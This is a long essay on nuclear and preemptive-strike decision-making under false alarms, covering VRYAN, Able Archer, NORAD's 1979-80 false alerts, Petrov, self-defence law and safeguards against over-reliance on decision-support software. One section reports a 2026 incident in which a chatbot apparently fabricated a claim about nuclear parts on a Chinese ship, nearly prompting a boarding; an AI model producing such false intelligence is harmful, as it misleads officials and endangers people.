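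The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the Soviet Union, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without a computer. The computer model held about 40,000 weighted elements, based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month.

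The model fixed total American power at 100 and scored Soviet power relative to it. The KGB's experts believed the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at a score of 60, but they wanted 70 to leave a margin. They regarded 40 as the critical line. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

This score was an index of relative strength, not a probability of attack. It could fall without any Soviet loss, because American power always counted as 100. If the Soviet score was 60 and the American economy and armed forces then grew by a third while the Soviet economy and armed forces stayed the same, the score would drop to 45. To infer a danger of war from a low score, the analysts had to assume that the United States might attack if it had decisive superiority. That assumption was the most important part of the warning, and they could not test it with data on budgets and currency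 reserves.

A partly censored passage links the score to a first strike. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The start of the next sentence is missing, but the rest reads "the USSR would launch a preemptive attack within a few weeks" of the score falling below that threshold. Readers therefore can't tell who made this claim or how much the board trusted it. Such an attack would also have been closer to preventive than preemptive, since a low score indicates weakness rather than an imminent enemy strike.

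The board did not treat the passage as proof of a plan. It saw no apparent tie between the model and any military plans, and it had no evidence that the Politburo had prepared for war because of the scores. It called the model's influence on Politburo thinking unclear, but suspected that a seemingly scientific number would have appealed to the top leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers.

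The model's bleak assessment may have been partly justified. The board used similar American simulations to estimate that, after a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed to meet its military objectives. But even a correct assessment of a country's weakness can leave its leaders with no information about whether anyone intends to exploit it.

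### How the search for warnings produced more of them

VRYAN also became the name of a worldwide effort to collect signs of attack. In May 1981 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told a conference that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. The KGB then sent its offices abroad lists of things to watch, which grew to include blood drives, slaughterhouses, and the movement of gold and fine jewellery. From February 1983 the offices in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.

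None of the KGB political officers working on VRYAN in London believed an attack was close, and two told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They sent reports anyway. A local campaign for blood donors matched an item on the list, so the office reported it, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. In March 1984 the office took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable. KGB reports usually left out specific sources, so readers in Moscow could not easily recognise a newspaper story. The board described a self-reinforcing cycle in which the leaders' fear produced more reports, which increased their fear.

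If a British town holds a blood drive in 90% of ordinary months and 95% of months before a war, a report of a blood drive should multiply the odds of war by only about 1.06. An official who mistakenly believes that blood drives are twice as likely before a war will double the estimated odds with each report, so ten reports will multiply them by about a thousand.

Software didn't cause this mistake. The officers in London knew what their superiors wanted and had little to gain by withholding it, and the KGB could have made the same mistake with paper files. The episode fits the view that how an organisation works determines the effect of these systems better than the view that software itself distorts judgement. But modern software that fuses thousands of reports would have the same problem if the people who write them are trying to satisfy a list.

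### The eight-minute warning

Soviet leaders also thought they were losing time. The board estimated that before the early 1980s, Soviet radars could give about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles and 5 to 15 minutes' warning of submarine-launched missiles. New satellites and radars raised this to about 30 minutes for land-based missiles and a little over 15 for submarine-launched ones. In late 1983, NATO began to deploy the Pershing II, a fast American missile, in West Germany. The Soviets calculated that this cut the warning of a first strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. In that time, their leaders would have had to confirm the attack, agree on a response and issue orders, probably while moving to a bunker.

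The calculation was based on too long a range for the Pershing II. The missile could fly 1,800 kilometres, which was not enough to reach Moscow from its planned sites, but Warsaw Pact sources put its range at 2,500 kilometres.

An error of this kind can make a first strike look better without changing anyone's estimate of the enemy's intentions. In the earlier example of a leader who can wait for a conclusive check, her strike threshold falls from 94% to 75% if she comes to believe that the chance of an attack before the check is 50% rather than 10%, even if that belief is wrong.

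### Able Archer and the doubts about the war scare

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, its annual exercise in releasing nuclear weapons. That year it tested new procedures and simulated moving NATO forces from normal readiness to a general alert. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and the Soviet side made more than 36 intelligence flights, significantly more than in earlier years.

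The American officers in charge of the exercise saw signs of this unusual alert and did nothing. The board thought they had acted correctly, but on instinct, since nobody had told them what the signs might mean. If they had raised their own alert as a precaution, Soviet intelligence could have reported a real change in American readiness.

American analysts disagreed for years about how frightened the Soviet leaders had been. Two intelligence estimates in 1984 concluded that those leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict and that their warnings of war were propaganda. The board criticised the estimates as far too certain. It thought the fear was real but its depth "difficult to gauge", and acknowledged that American intelligence had detected no large-scale Soviet preparations for an attack on NATO.

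Some historians think the board overcorrected. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles used the archives of former Warsaw Pact states to argue that the eastern side understood that Able Archer was an exercise, and that the East's own warning programme was still at an early stage in 1983.

Neither body of evidence fully shows what the top Soviet leaders believed. The board relied heavily on sources such as Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who defected to Britain. He could see what Moscow was asking for but not what the Politburo believed. Records from allied capitals are also incomplete, because Soviet leaders didn't share every fear with their allies. Critics of decision-support software can use VRYAN as an example of how a frightened organisation gathers apparent proof of its fears, but not as evidence that a falling score makes leaders attack, because the known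 scores stayed above 40 and the Soviet Union didn't attack.

The scare faded from mid-1984. The board thought this was probably mainly because the expected attack had not come, although several of the most suspicious leaders had also died or lost their posts. Soviet leaders could discover their mistake only because they waited. If they had struck first, they would probably have kept believing that an attack had been imminent.

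### American false alarms in 1979 and 1980

Missile alarms put people under much more immediate pressure than a monthly score does. They also concern an attack that seems to have begun, so a leader who responds intends to retaliate, but is striking first if the alarm is false.

| Date | What the screens showed | What people checked | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack, with over 200 missiles from submarines | Satellites and radars, which showed no launches | Under 6 minutes |
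| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles from submarines, then 200, then 2,020 land-based missiles | The same sensors, and the screens at other command posts | Doubts within minutes, 32 minutes to end the emergency conference |
| 6 June 1980 | About 2,000 land-based missiles | The same sensors | 17 minutes to end the bomber alert |
| 26 September 1983 (Soviet) | 1 land-based missile, then 4 more | Whether a real attack would be so small | A few minutes |

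The three American alarms came from computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attack. In November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning screens. GAO attributed this to test data that someone had put into the working system by mistake. But NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

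The simulated attack was convincing by design. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes a full-scale attack aimed at command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, the targets American officers would have expected. In a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter how officers recognised the false alarm. Within a minute, officers at other command posts noticed that the warning satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected nothing either.

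Ten fighters had already taken off, and so had the president's emergency command plane, without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown's account is probably more reliable because he had the records and was writing less than two weeks after the alarm, although he also had a reason to reassure the president.

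The fault in June 1980 was much cruder. NORAD kept its communication lines open by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) give three reasons why officers soon disbelieved the warning: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts had different numbers on their screens. At one point the Pentagon's display indicated that 220 missiles had already landed.

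Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, ordered crews to start their engines less than two minutes after the first false display. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) explains that the command did this even though it knew the data were ambiguous, so that the bombers could escape if the attack was real. The command did the same on 6 June, when NORAD was running the system in its earlier configuration to find the fault. Afterwards, the command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor readings, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

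Hart and Goldwater judged that the human part of the system had worked, and there is good evidence for this. But the officers could also see readings from some of the sensors alongside the processed warning, and the two didn't match. A leader reading an AI assessment may not have that advantage. If software had combined the sensor readings and the false message into a single estimate, the officers might never have seen the mismatch that revealed the error.

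### Luck and routine

The officers were also lucky in the timing. In March 1980 a Soviet submarine force launched four training missiles near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, and one missile's predicted path was so unusual that American officers held an emergency conference. If the chip had failed during that launch, the satellites would have been detecting real missiles, and the officers would have lost their best reason to doubt the screens. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, objects to official confidence in human safeguards on similar grounds. He thinks officials might have reacted more dangerously if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis.

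At least one senior official came close to acting on a false warning. The military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, woke him to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better, since that alarm began at about 2.26 a.m. in Washington and involved a similar number of missiles. Brzezinski had used the few minutes he had to ask for confirmation, which worked because someone was able to check the warning in time.

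False or ambiguous signals were also part of daily work. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences about sensor signals or settings between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about signals that might have been a threat to North America. Only four led to a threat assessment conference, the next level of emergency call, which brings in more senior officers. None led to a missile attack conference, which includes the president.

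That much practice probably helped officers stay calm, but it could also have taught them to expect every alarm to be false. According to the Department of Defense memo, Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one. An officer who dismisses every warning will almost always be right, so his record won't reveal the problem until there is an attack.

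After newspapers reported the November 1979 incident, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists asked the Pentagon whether American precautions during a false alarm might set off one in the Soviet Union, the kind of reciprocal fear in Schelling's model. The official who answered expressed only the hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

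### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre near Moscow, told his superiors within minutes that the alarm was false. He later said he had thought the chances of a real attack were about even. Investigators eventually blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

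Petrov had less information than the Americans. Ground radars could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, so he had no quick way to confirm or rule out the launches. He relied partly on his distrust of the satellite system, which he thought had entered service too early, and partly on his belief that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

The second reason, the small number of missiles, can be strong evidence of a false alarm. Suppose only one real attack in a hundred would begin with as few as five missiles, but half of all false alarms would show that few. Seeing five missiles then divides the odds of a real attack by 50, which turns an even chance into about 2%. This calculation depends on knowing how the enemy would attack. Soviet leaders feared that a handful of Pershing IIs might destroy their command posts before anyone could respond, and an officer who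 shared that fear could have seen a small number of missiles as a reason for alarm.

Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors would have had to make their own decision if he had reported a real attack, though popular accounts often describe him as the man who saved the world. Most of the story comes from interviews he gave years later. In some, he suggested that colleagues with a purely military education might have passed the alarm on as they had been taught. This supports the view that training matters, but it is only his opinion about people who never faced the same test.

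### The Chinese ship

The false report about nuclear parts on a Chinese ship, which circulated across the American military in the spring of 2026, was a written claim rather than a warning on a screen. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

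Retellings of the CNN story differ on whether an analyst or a chatbot made the mistake. The Straits Times reports that an analyst wrongly identified the ship's cargo and had AI help in preparing the report. Barrientos, in *One AI Claim About a Chinese Ship*, writes that a chatbot fabricated the claim. Both could be true if the chatbot misidentified the cargo and the analyst accepted its answer, which would be an error of commission. If the analyst misidentified the cargo and used the chatbot only to write the report, the chatbot's main effect may have been to make a bad judgement look more professional.

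The report then spread before anyone checked it, and officials stopped the boarding only after aircraft had taken off. The public accounts leave out who found the mistake, what they compared the report with, and whether the report included a confidence level. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, older, lower-end chatbots are particularly likely to produce false results, but the type of chatbot the analyst used would not explain why the report spread so far unchecked.

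Having more time doesn't seem to have led to an earlier check in this case. The officers at NORAD had minutes, but their procedures required them to check a warning against the sensor data. A boarding normally takes hours to prepare, yet nobody seems to have looked for the evidence behind the claim about the cargo until the aircraft were in the air.

The incident is weaker evidence about first strikes. The United States was not expecting an attack from China, and it planned to board a merchant ship, not to destroy Chinese forces. No threat score or probability of attack appears in the accounts. Even after a boarding, China could have responded without going to war, for example by protesting, imposing sanctions or seizing an American ship. The incident does show that an analyst can fail to catch a false claim written with AI's help, and that armed forces can move because of it, which the laboratory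 experiments on machine advice could not establish.

### How rarely states strike first

Wars that begin because one side expects an imminent attack are very rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and classified only three as preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He found that other motives were important even in those three. He argued that leaders often hold back because of the political damage that attacking first would do.

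Hours before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, an intelligence source warned the Israeli government that war would begin that day. The chief of staff asked to strike Syria first from the air. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, largely because she feared that Israel would lose American support if it appeared to have started the war. Israel suffered heavy losses in the first days. Meir's reasoning resembles the threshold model with a large political loss added to the other losses from striking first.

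Reiter's count is strong evidence against the view that fear of attack regularly pushes leaders into war. It also supports the objection that responsibility for starting a war weighs heavily on them. But although the count shows that few wars began this way, it doesn't show how often leaders who fear an attack strike first. To estimate that, researchers would need to count the crises in which leaders expected an attack and held back, and many of those left few records.

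The count also leaves out smaller uses of force, such as the *Vincennes* disaster, which did not start a war between states. If decision-support software makes such incidents more common, a list of wars may not show the increase for decades. Also, no leader in the period Reiter studied received estimates from machine learning or a language model.

Mistaken nuclear strikes would matter even if they were very rare. If the chance of one were 1 in 200 each year, there would be about a 70% chance of 70 years passing without one. That record would look reassuring, but the chance of at least one mistaken strike in a century would be about 39%.

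### What averted disasters can prove

Some people see the false alarms as evidence of how often warning systems fail, while others see them as evidence that people catch the failures. The incidents support both conclusions because an alarm becomes a famous near miss only if the equipment failed and somebody noticed.

The four American threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980 and Petrov's alarm were five serious warnings that ended without a nuclear launch. Five escapes cannot rule out even a very high risk. If each warning had carried a 45% chance of nuclear war, there would still have been about a 5% chance of avoiding war all five times. The details suggest that the real risk was much lower, because the American officers soon doubted what their screens showed and the president never had to decide. These details are better evidence of the risk than the number of escapes. They may still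 be skewed towards alarms that ended safely, because a nuclear war might have left nobody to study the alarm that caused it.

The records are also incomplete. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no record of false information caused by faults in its computers and communications, although its officers told Hart and Goldwater that this happened two or three times a year. Mistakes that people caught within seconds are therefore missing, which makes human checks look less reliable than they were. Governments also keep some failures secret or describe a mistaken attack as justified self-defence, and these omissions make the checks look more reliable than they were.

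Having several people review a warning also adds little protection if they all rely on the same assessment, as the five advisers do when they adopt one program's answer. In the ship's case, the public record shows that one check eventually worked, but it doesn't show how many officers had already read and believed the report.

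## Whether law, rules and design can remove the pressure

Officers recognised the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 partly because their procedures required them to check warnings against the sensors. Governments can write similar procedures for newer software, and international law already limits when a state may use force first. The law mainly governs the final decision to strike, but the design of a warning system can change the estimate that reaches the leader.

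### When a state may lawfully strike first

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other. Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, explains how this right depends on timing:

| Stage of the attack | May the victim use force? |
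|---|---|
| Under way | Yes |
| Over, but part of a continuing campaign | Yes, on the general view, to prevent the next attack |
| Over, with no more in prospect | Only within a reasonable time, after which force is an unlawful reprisal |
| Imminent | Disputed |
| Merely possible | No |

Lawyers disagree about whether international law allows anticipatory self-defence, the legal term closest to preemptive action. Opponents point out that Article 51 of the UN Charter mentions only an attack that occurs. Supporters rely on older customary law, especially a letter by the US secretary of state Daniel Webster about the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Webster demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Roscini thinks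 that if the law allows anticipatory self-defence at all, an attack counts as imminent only when it is unavoidable and so close that no time remains to try anything else.

Some lawyers prefer a looser test, under which a state may act in the last feasible window of opportunity before an attack. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, note that supporters apply it particularly to cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. In the earlier example of enemy aircraft that will disperse tomorrow, the strict test forbids a strike because the leader still has a day to talk. Under the looser test, she could argue that tomorrow will be too late to defend her country effectively. The looser test could therefore provide a legal justification for the kind of strike that early warning makes more tempting.

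Force must also be necessary, which means that no peaceful alternative, such as negotiation or sanctions, is reasonably available. A state doesn't have to try alternatives that it can reasonably expect to fail. This test differs from the strike threshold. With a threshold of 60%, the formula favours striking at 61%, despite a 39% chance that the enemy is peaceful. The law sets no percentage, but a leader who could still call the other government would struggle to show that she had no alternative.

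### Whether a forecast can show that an attack is imminent

Deeks, Lubell and Murray expected states to use machine learning to estimate how likely another country's preparations were to end in an attack. They thought such software might encourage leaders considering war to compare the harm from false alarms with the harm from missed attacks. Health officials routinely make a similar comparison, but the three lawyers doubted that these leaders were as careful.

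But they thought a conventional attack would be much harder to predict than a cyberattack is to detect, because a cyberattack leaves patterns in network traffic. States have suffered few recognised armed attacks since 1945, and the circumstances of those attacks were very different. Governments also sometimes pretend to prepare for war to put pressure on a rival, as Iraq did when it moved troops towards Kuwait in the 1990s.

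Programmers would also have to turn "imminent" into code. A government that reads the law permissively and one that reads it cautiously would train their software on different past cases. When a program labelled an attack imminent, the label might look like a neutral finding but reflect its government's legal position.

Even an accurate forecast may not show that an attack is imminent, because that depends on timing as well as probability. Suppose a program correctly gives a 95% chance that a neighbour will attack within five years. If the risk is the same every day, the chance of an attack on any given day is only about 1 in 600.

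Some lawyers would change the law instead. Roscini discusses a suggestion by Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard that the idea of imminence should expand if AI can predict attacks better than people can. Software might predict, for example, that an erratic head of state will eventually attack a neighbour. Removing that leader now could spare the civilians who would die in the later war.

Roscini objects that this treats a probability as a certainty. He adds that even if an attack is certain, force isn't yet necessary when the attack is years away, because there is still time for diplomacy. The second objection is stronger because it would hold even as the software improved. However, an enemy can also use those years to arm, which was Israel's argument for bombing the Osirak reactor. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the bombing.

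### What a government could disclose

A government that strikes first may have to justify itself to the Security Council, its allies, its public and occasionally the International Court of Justice. Deeks and colleagues think other states and the public would reject the explanation "We went to war because the computer told us to." They also think a bare estimate of 90% is a poor basis for a leader's decision, because she might act on it without knowing where it came from. The software should at least list its evidence, such as satellite images of troop movements and the other state's past behaviour in similar situations. The leader could then add what she knew and notice what was missing.

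Explaining a strike to the public is harder, because governments want to protect their sources and engineers may not know how much weight a neural network gave to troop movements or social media posts. But a government can publish a satellite image without publishing the program that analysed it. Deeks and colleagues cite Israel's 2007 attack on the al Kibar site in Syria, where openness about the information behind the strike helped persuade other states that it was legitimate.

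After a preemptive strike, the main dispute is whether the other side intended to attack. Images might not settle it, because they can show a suspected reactor more easily than an intention. Publishing the full list of warning signs would also show rivals what to hide.

According to Deeks's brief for Erskine, the strike would probably be unlawful if the software was wrong, unless the state had made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or had another accepted excuse. That rule would give governments a reason to test their systems and protect the data from tampering. But Roscini cites a 2003 judgment in which the International Court of Justice called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", with no room for discretion. A leader who sincerely believed a bad estimate might therefore have no legal defence.

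Roscini also suggests that AI could raise the standard of care, because a state must consider all the information reasonably available to it. This could partly offset a leader's fear of ignoring a warning, because an inquiry after a mistaken strike could look for doubts the leader had dismissed. But legal judgments come slowly. The 2003 judgment concerned American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988.

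### American rules on software that advises

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It requires AI in those weapons to use technologies and data that the relevant staff can understand and audit. Staff also need to be able to understand and audit an attack-warning system, but the directive doesn't cover software that only advises a human.

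On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support software, and who was responsible for reducing the harm such systems could do to civilians (Gallego 2026). In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending and recommended tighter definitions of autonomous weapons, but these alone would not bring advisory software under the directive.

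Gallego argued in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that taking humans out of decisions to kill makes it "easier for you to go to war". A rule requiring human approval would not be enough for decision-support software, because the person approving may defer to the software.

Other rules could help. NSPM-11 rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security but ordered a new policy for governing AI in national security systems, which could include advisory software. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though its approval doesn't make them law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy emphasises speed. It calls for making new commercial models available to the military within 30 days of public release, and its leading projects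 include AI agents for battle management and decision support.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover these systems. They would make one named person accountable for each attack in which software suggested the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would have to review every such target at each stage, and the software would have to keep a readable record of its reasoning. Lawyers would review the software as they review weapons. The head of government is already accountable for the decision to strike first, so it would be more useful to name an officer who is accountable for the threat estimate. That officer would need to be accountable for false alarms as well as missed attacks.

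### International commitments

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. States that endorse it say they should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, judge its output in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. This addresses the critics' main concern more directly than the Pentagon's directive does, but the declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't provide for inspections.

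In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement doesn't cover conventional strikes or the advice leaders receive. A president who accepted without question a computer's estimate of a 90% chance of attack, and personally ordered a nuclear launch, would still be complying with the statement.

### The reasonable commander

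The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. Dorsey (2025) argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* that decision-support software can weaken a commander's judgement of proportionality by reducing it to a calculation. Some armed forces already require a more senior officer to approve a strike if the expected number of civilian deaths is above a set limit. A commander who sees an estimate below the limit may stop asking whether those deaths are justified.

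Dorsey writes about attacks during a war. The decision to start a war comes under the law of self-defence, whose separate proportionality rule limits the whole response to what defence requires. The reasonable commander standard is still a useful comparison. It suggests that a reasonable leader would ask what the estimate left out and whether she could wait, rather than strike just because an alert had sounded.

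However, the standard could weaken over time. If every headquarters relies on software, deferring to it may start to look like what a reasonable commander does. To prevent this, doctrine and training would have to make checking the output part of the commander's job.

### Showing base rates and sources

A warning screen could show how often similar alarms have been real. This would make it harder for a leader to mistake a high score for a high chance of attack. In the earlier example of a system that is right 99% of the time, the screen would show that in ordinary times only about one alarm in a hundred comes before an attack.

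Medical research suggests that giving counts instead of percentages can help. In a 1998 study by Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer, 48 doctors estimated the chance that a patient with a positive test was ill. They reasoned correctly in 10% of cases when the information came as percentages and in 46%, still under half, when it came as numbers of patients. A warning system would also have to show a range, because nobody knows the base rate of surprise attacks precisely. Showing the peacetime rate during a crisis might lead people to dismiss a real warning.

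A list of sources would help with a different mistake, in which staff count one observation twice or rely on old information. At Minab, a reviewer who saw when the target record was last compared with an image could have realised that it might be out of date. But more detail can make a recommendation more persuasive without making it more accurate. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* became more willing to approve the strikes the software recommended when they knew more about the information behind them. The screen should therefore also show evidence against an attack and list the checks nobody has made.

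A leader could read these additions in perhaps a minute. Most of the work would come earlier, because staff would have to trace each report to its origin and keep records of false alarms.

### Recording a human estimate first

If a leader and her advisers write down their own estimates before they see the computer's, they can later check how much it changed their minds. In the earlier example, a leader who would have guessed 50% settled on 65% after seeing the computer's estimate of 80%. If she had written down her original figure, she could ask what information behind the computer's estimate justified the 15-point increase. The increase might be justified, so the aim is to make her examine it rather than to prevent it.

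Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested whether design can reduce over-reliance on AI advice in an experiment published in 2021. They asked 199 people to improve meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing its advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Senior officials might also dislike the extra step and tell their staff to remove it.

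The West Point cadets also answered before seeing advice, but since all of them did so, that experiment can't show whether it helped.

A first estimate is also less independent than it appears if the advisers have already been looking at a map that the same software produced. At least one of them would need to work from the original reports. Each should write an estimate separately, so that the most senior person doesn't influence the others.

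This might take ten minutes in a slow crisis, but a missile alert may not leave that long. Staff could instead update their estimates every morning, so that the leader would have a recent human judgement to compare with any alarm.

### Independent confirmation

Requiring a second source can stop one faulty reading from leading to an order to fire. The American false alarms provide good evidence for this. But confirmation also makes it easier to miss a real attack. Suppose two independent systems each detect 90% of attacks and raise a false alarm on 1% of peaceful days:

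| Rule for alerting the leader | False alarms in 10,000 peaceful days | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| One system raises the alarm | 100 | 90% |
| Both raise the alarm | 1 | 81% |
| Either raises the alarm | 199 | 99% |

A government that fears a surprise attack will be tempted by the third rule, which nearly doubles the number of false alarms. It could instead let one alarm trigger defensive steps and require both alarms before anyone considers using force. In another brief for Erskine, Benjamin Zala similarly advises governments to limit what they use AI-assisted warnings for. One use he favours is calculating evasive manoeuvres, which could protect forces without attacking anyone.

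The second source must also be hard to deceive. Deeks and colleagues describe how an attacker could try to start a war between two other countries by launching a cyberattack on one from computers in the other, then adding fake communications, forged videos and automated social media accounts. Several inputs to the victim's software would then agree because one attacker had produced them all.

The delay depends on the threat. Officers can check another missile sensor in minutes, but South Korea took several weeks to conclude that North Korea had sunk one of its warships in 2010. A leader who expected another attack within the hour could not wait that long.

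### A required waiting period

A government could forbid a first strike until a fixed time after a warning. The delay would stop fear from leading immediately to a strike and leave time for new evidence, even if everyone involved already believed the estimate.

In the earlier example of a satellite pass an hour away, waiting had the lower expected loss even for a leader who put the chance of attack at 65%. That would change only if a planned attack had more than about an 81% chance of coming before the image.

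If no new evidence arrives, the leader bears the risk of waiting and gains nothing. Extra time also does not ensure that anyone checks the warning, as the case of the Chinese ship suggests. A useful rule would therefore name the checks officers must complete during the wait and who is responsible for each.

If a rule made leaders wait a fixed number of minutes before striking, an enemy who knew the number could try to attack within that time. Keeping the rule secret would avoid this but do nothing to reassure a frightened rival. Forces that could survive a first attack would help more, because their government could wait openly and still be able to retaliate. Leaders would also want an exception for an attack already under way, but the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 looked like such attacks. For missile warnings, the rule might have to require a particular sensor check instead of a fixed wait.

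### Several explanations, each with two weights

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed another safeguard in its 1990 review of the Soviet war scare. On the most serious questions, it wanted analysts to describe every major explanation of the evidence and give each one two weights, the probability that it was correct and the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it.

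The board applied this to the American estimates of 1984. Soviet leaders might have been spreading propaganda to stop the United States from deploying new weapons, or exaggerating the danger because of a power struggle or a weak economy. Or they might really have feared an American first strike. The board thought an analyst in 1984 could reasonably have considered either of the first two the most likely, but wrongly rejecting the third would have been far more dangerous than wrongly rejecting either of the others.

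The board gave no numbers, but suppose the three probabilities were 50%, 35% and 15%, and the harm from wrongly rejecting each explanation was 5, 10 and 100. Multiplying each probability by its harm gives 2.5, 3.5 and 15, so the least likely explanation deserves the most attention. That would justify modest precautions, such as making a military exercise look less like preparation for war. The board recommended reviewing how the United States managed its exercises.

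The same method could increase the pressure to strike if applied carelessly to a warning of attack. In the earlier example of troops near a border, the staff put the chance of attack at 35%. If the screen shows only the loss of 100 from being struck first, the danger looks overwhelming. The leader also needs to see the loss from wrongly rejecting the peaceful explanations. Striking a peaceful enemy would mean a loss of 60, while failing to strike a hostile one would mean a loss 40 greater than striking it. Weighted by probability, the loss from striking wrongly is 0.65 × 60, or 39, and the added loss from waiting wrongly is 0.35 × 40, or 14, so she should wait.

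This measure works against the habit of settling on one explanation, whether alarming or reassuring. The board warned that analysts who look for a single strong conclusion tend to underestimate change and assume that an enemy thinks as they do. It did not want rival teams to argue for different conclusions, because it thought this rewarded debating skill.

The evidence for the board's method comes mostly from hindsight, since the board relied partly on information that analysts lacked in 1984. It also didn't test whether leaders make better decisions when they see weights for two explanations. A case from the 1962 Cuban missile crisis shows why a second explanation matters. American depth charges were exploding near a Soviet submarine, and its commander was ready to fire a nuclear torpedo. As Roscini tells it, another officer refused to agree because the explosions didn't prove that war had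 begun.

Writing a full set of explanations could take a staff several hours, too long for a missile alert. Officers could prepare a short list of possible causes in advance, such as an attack, a test launch, a computer fault or an accidental launch, and the quickest way to check each. The board expected intelligence agencies to adopt its method only if policymakers insisted on it.
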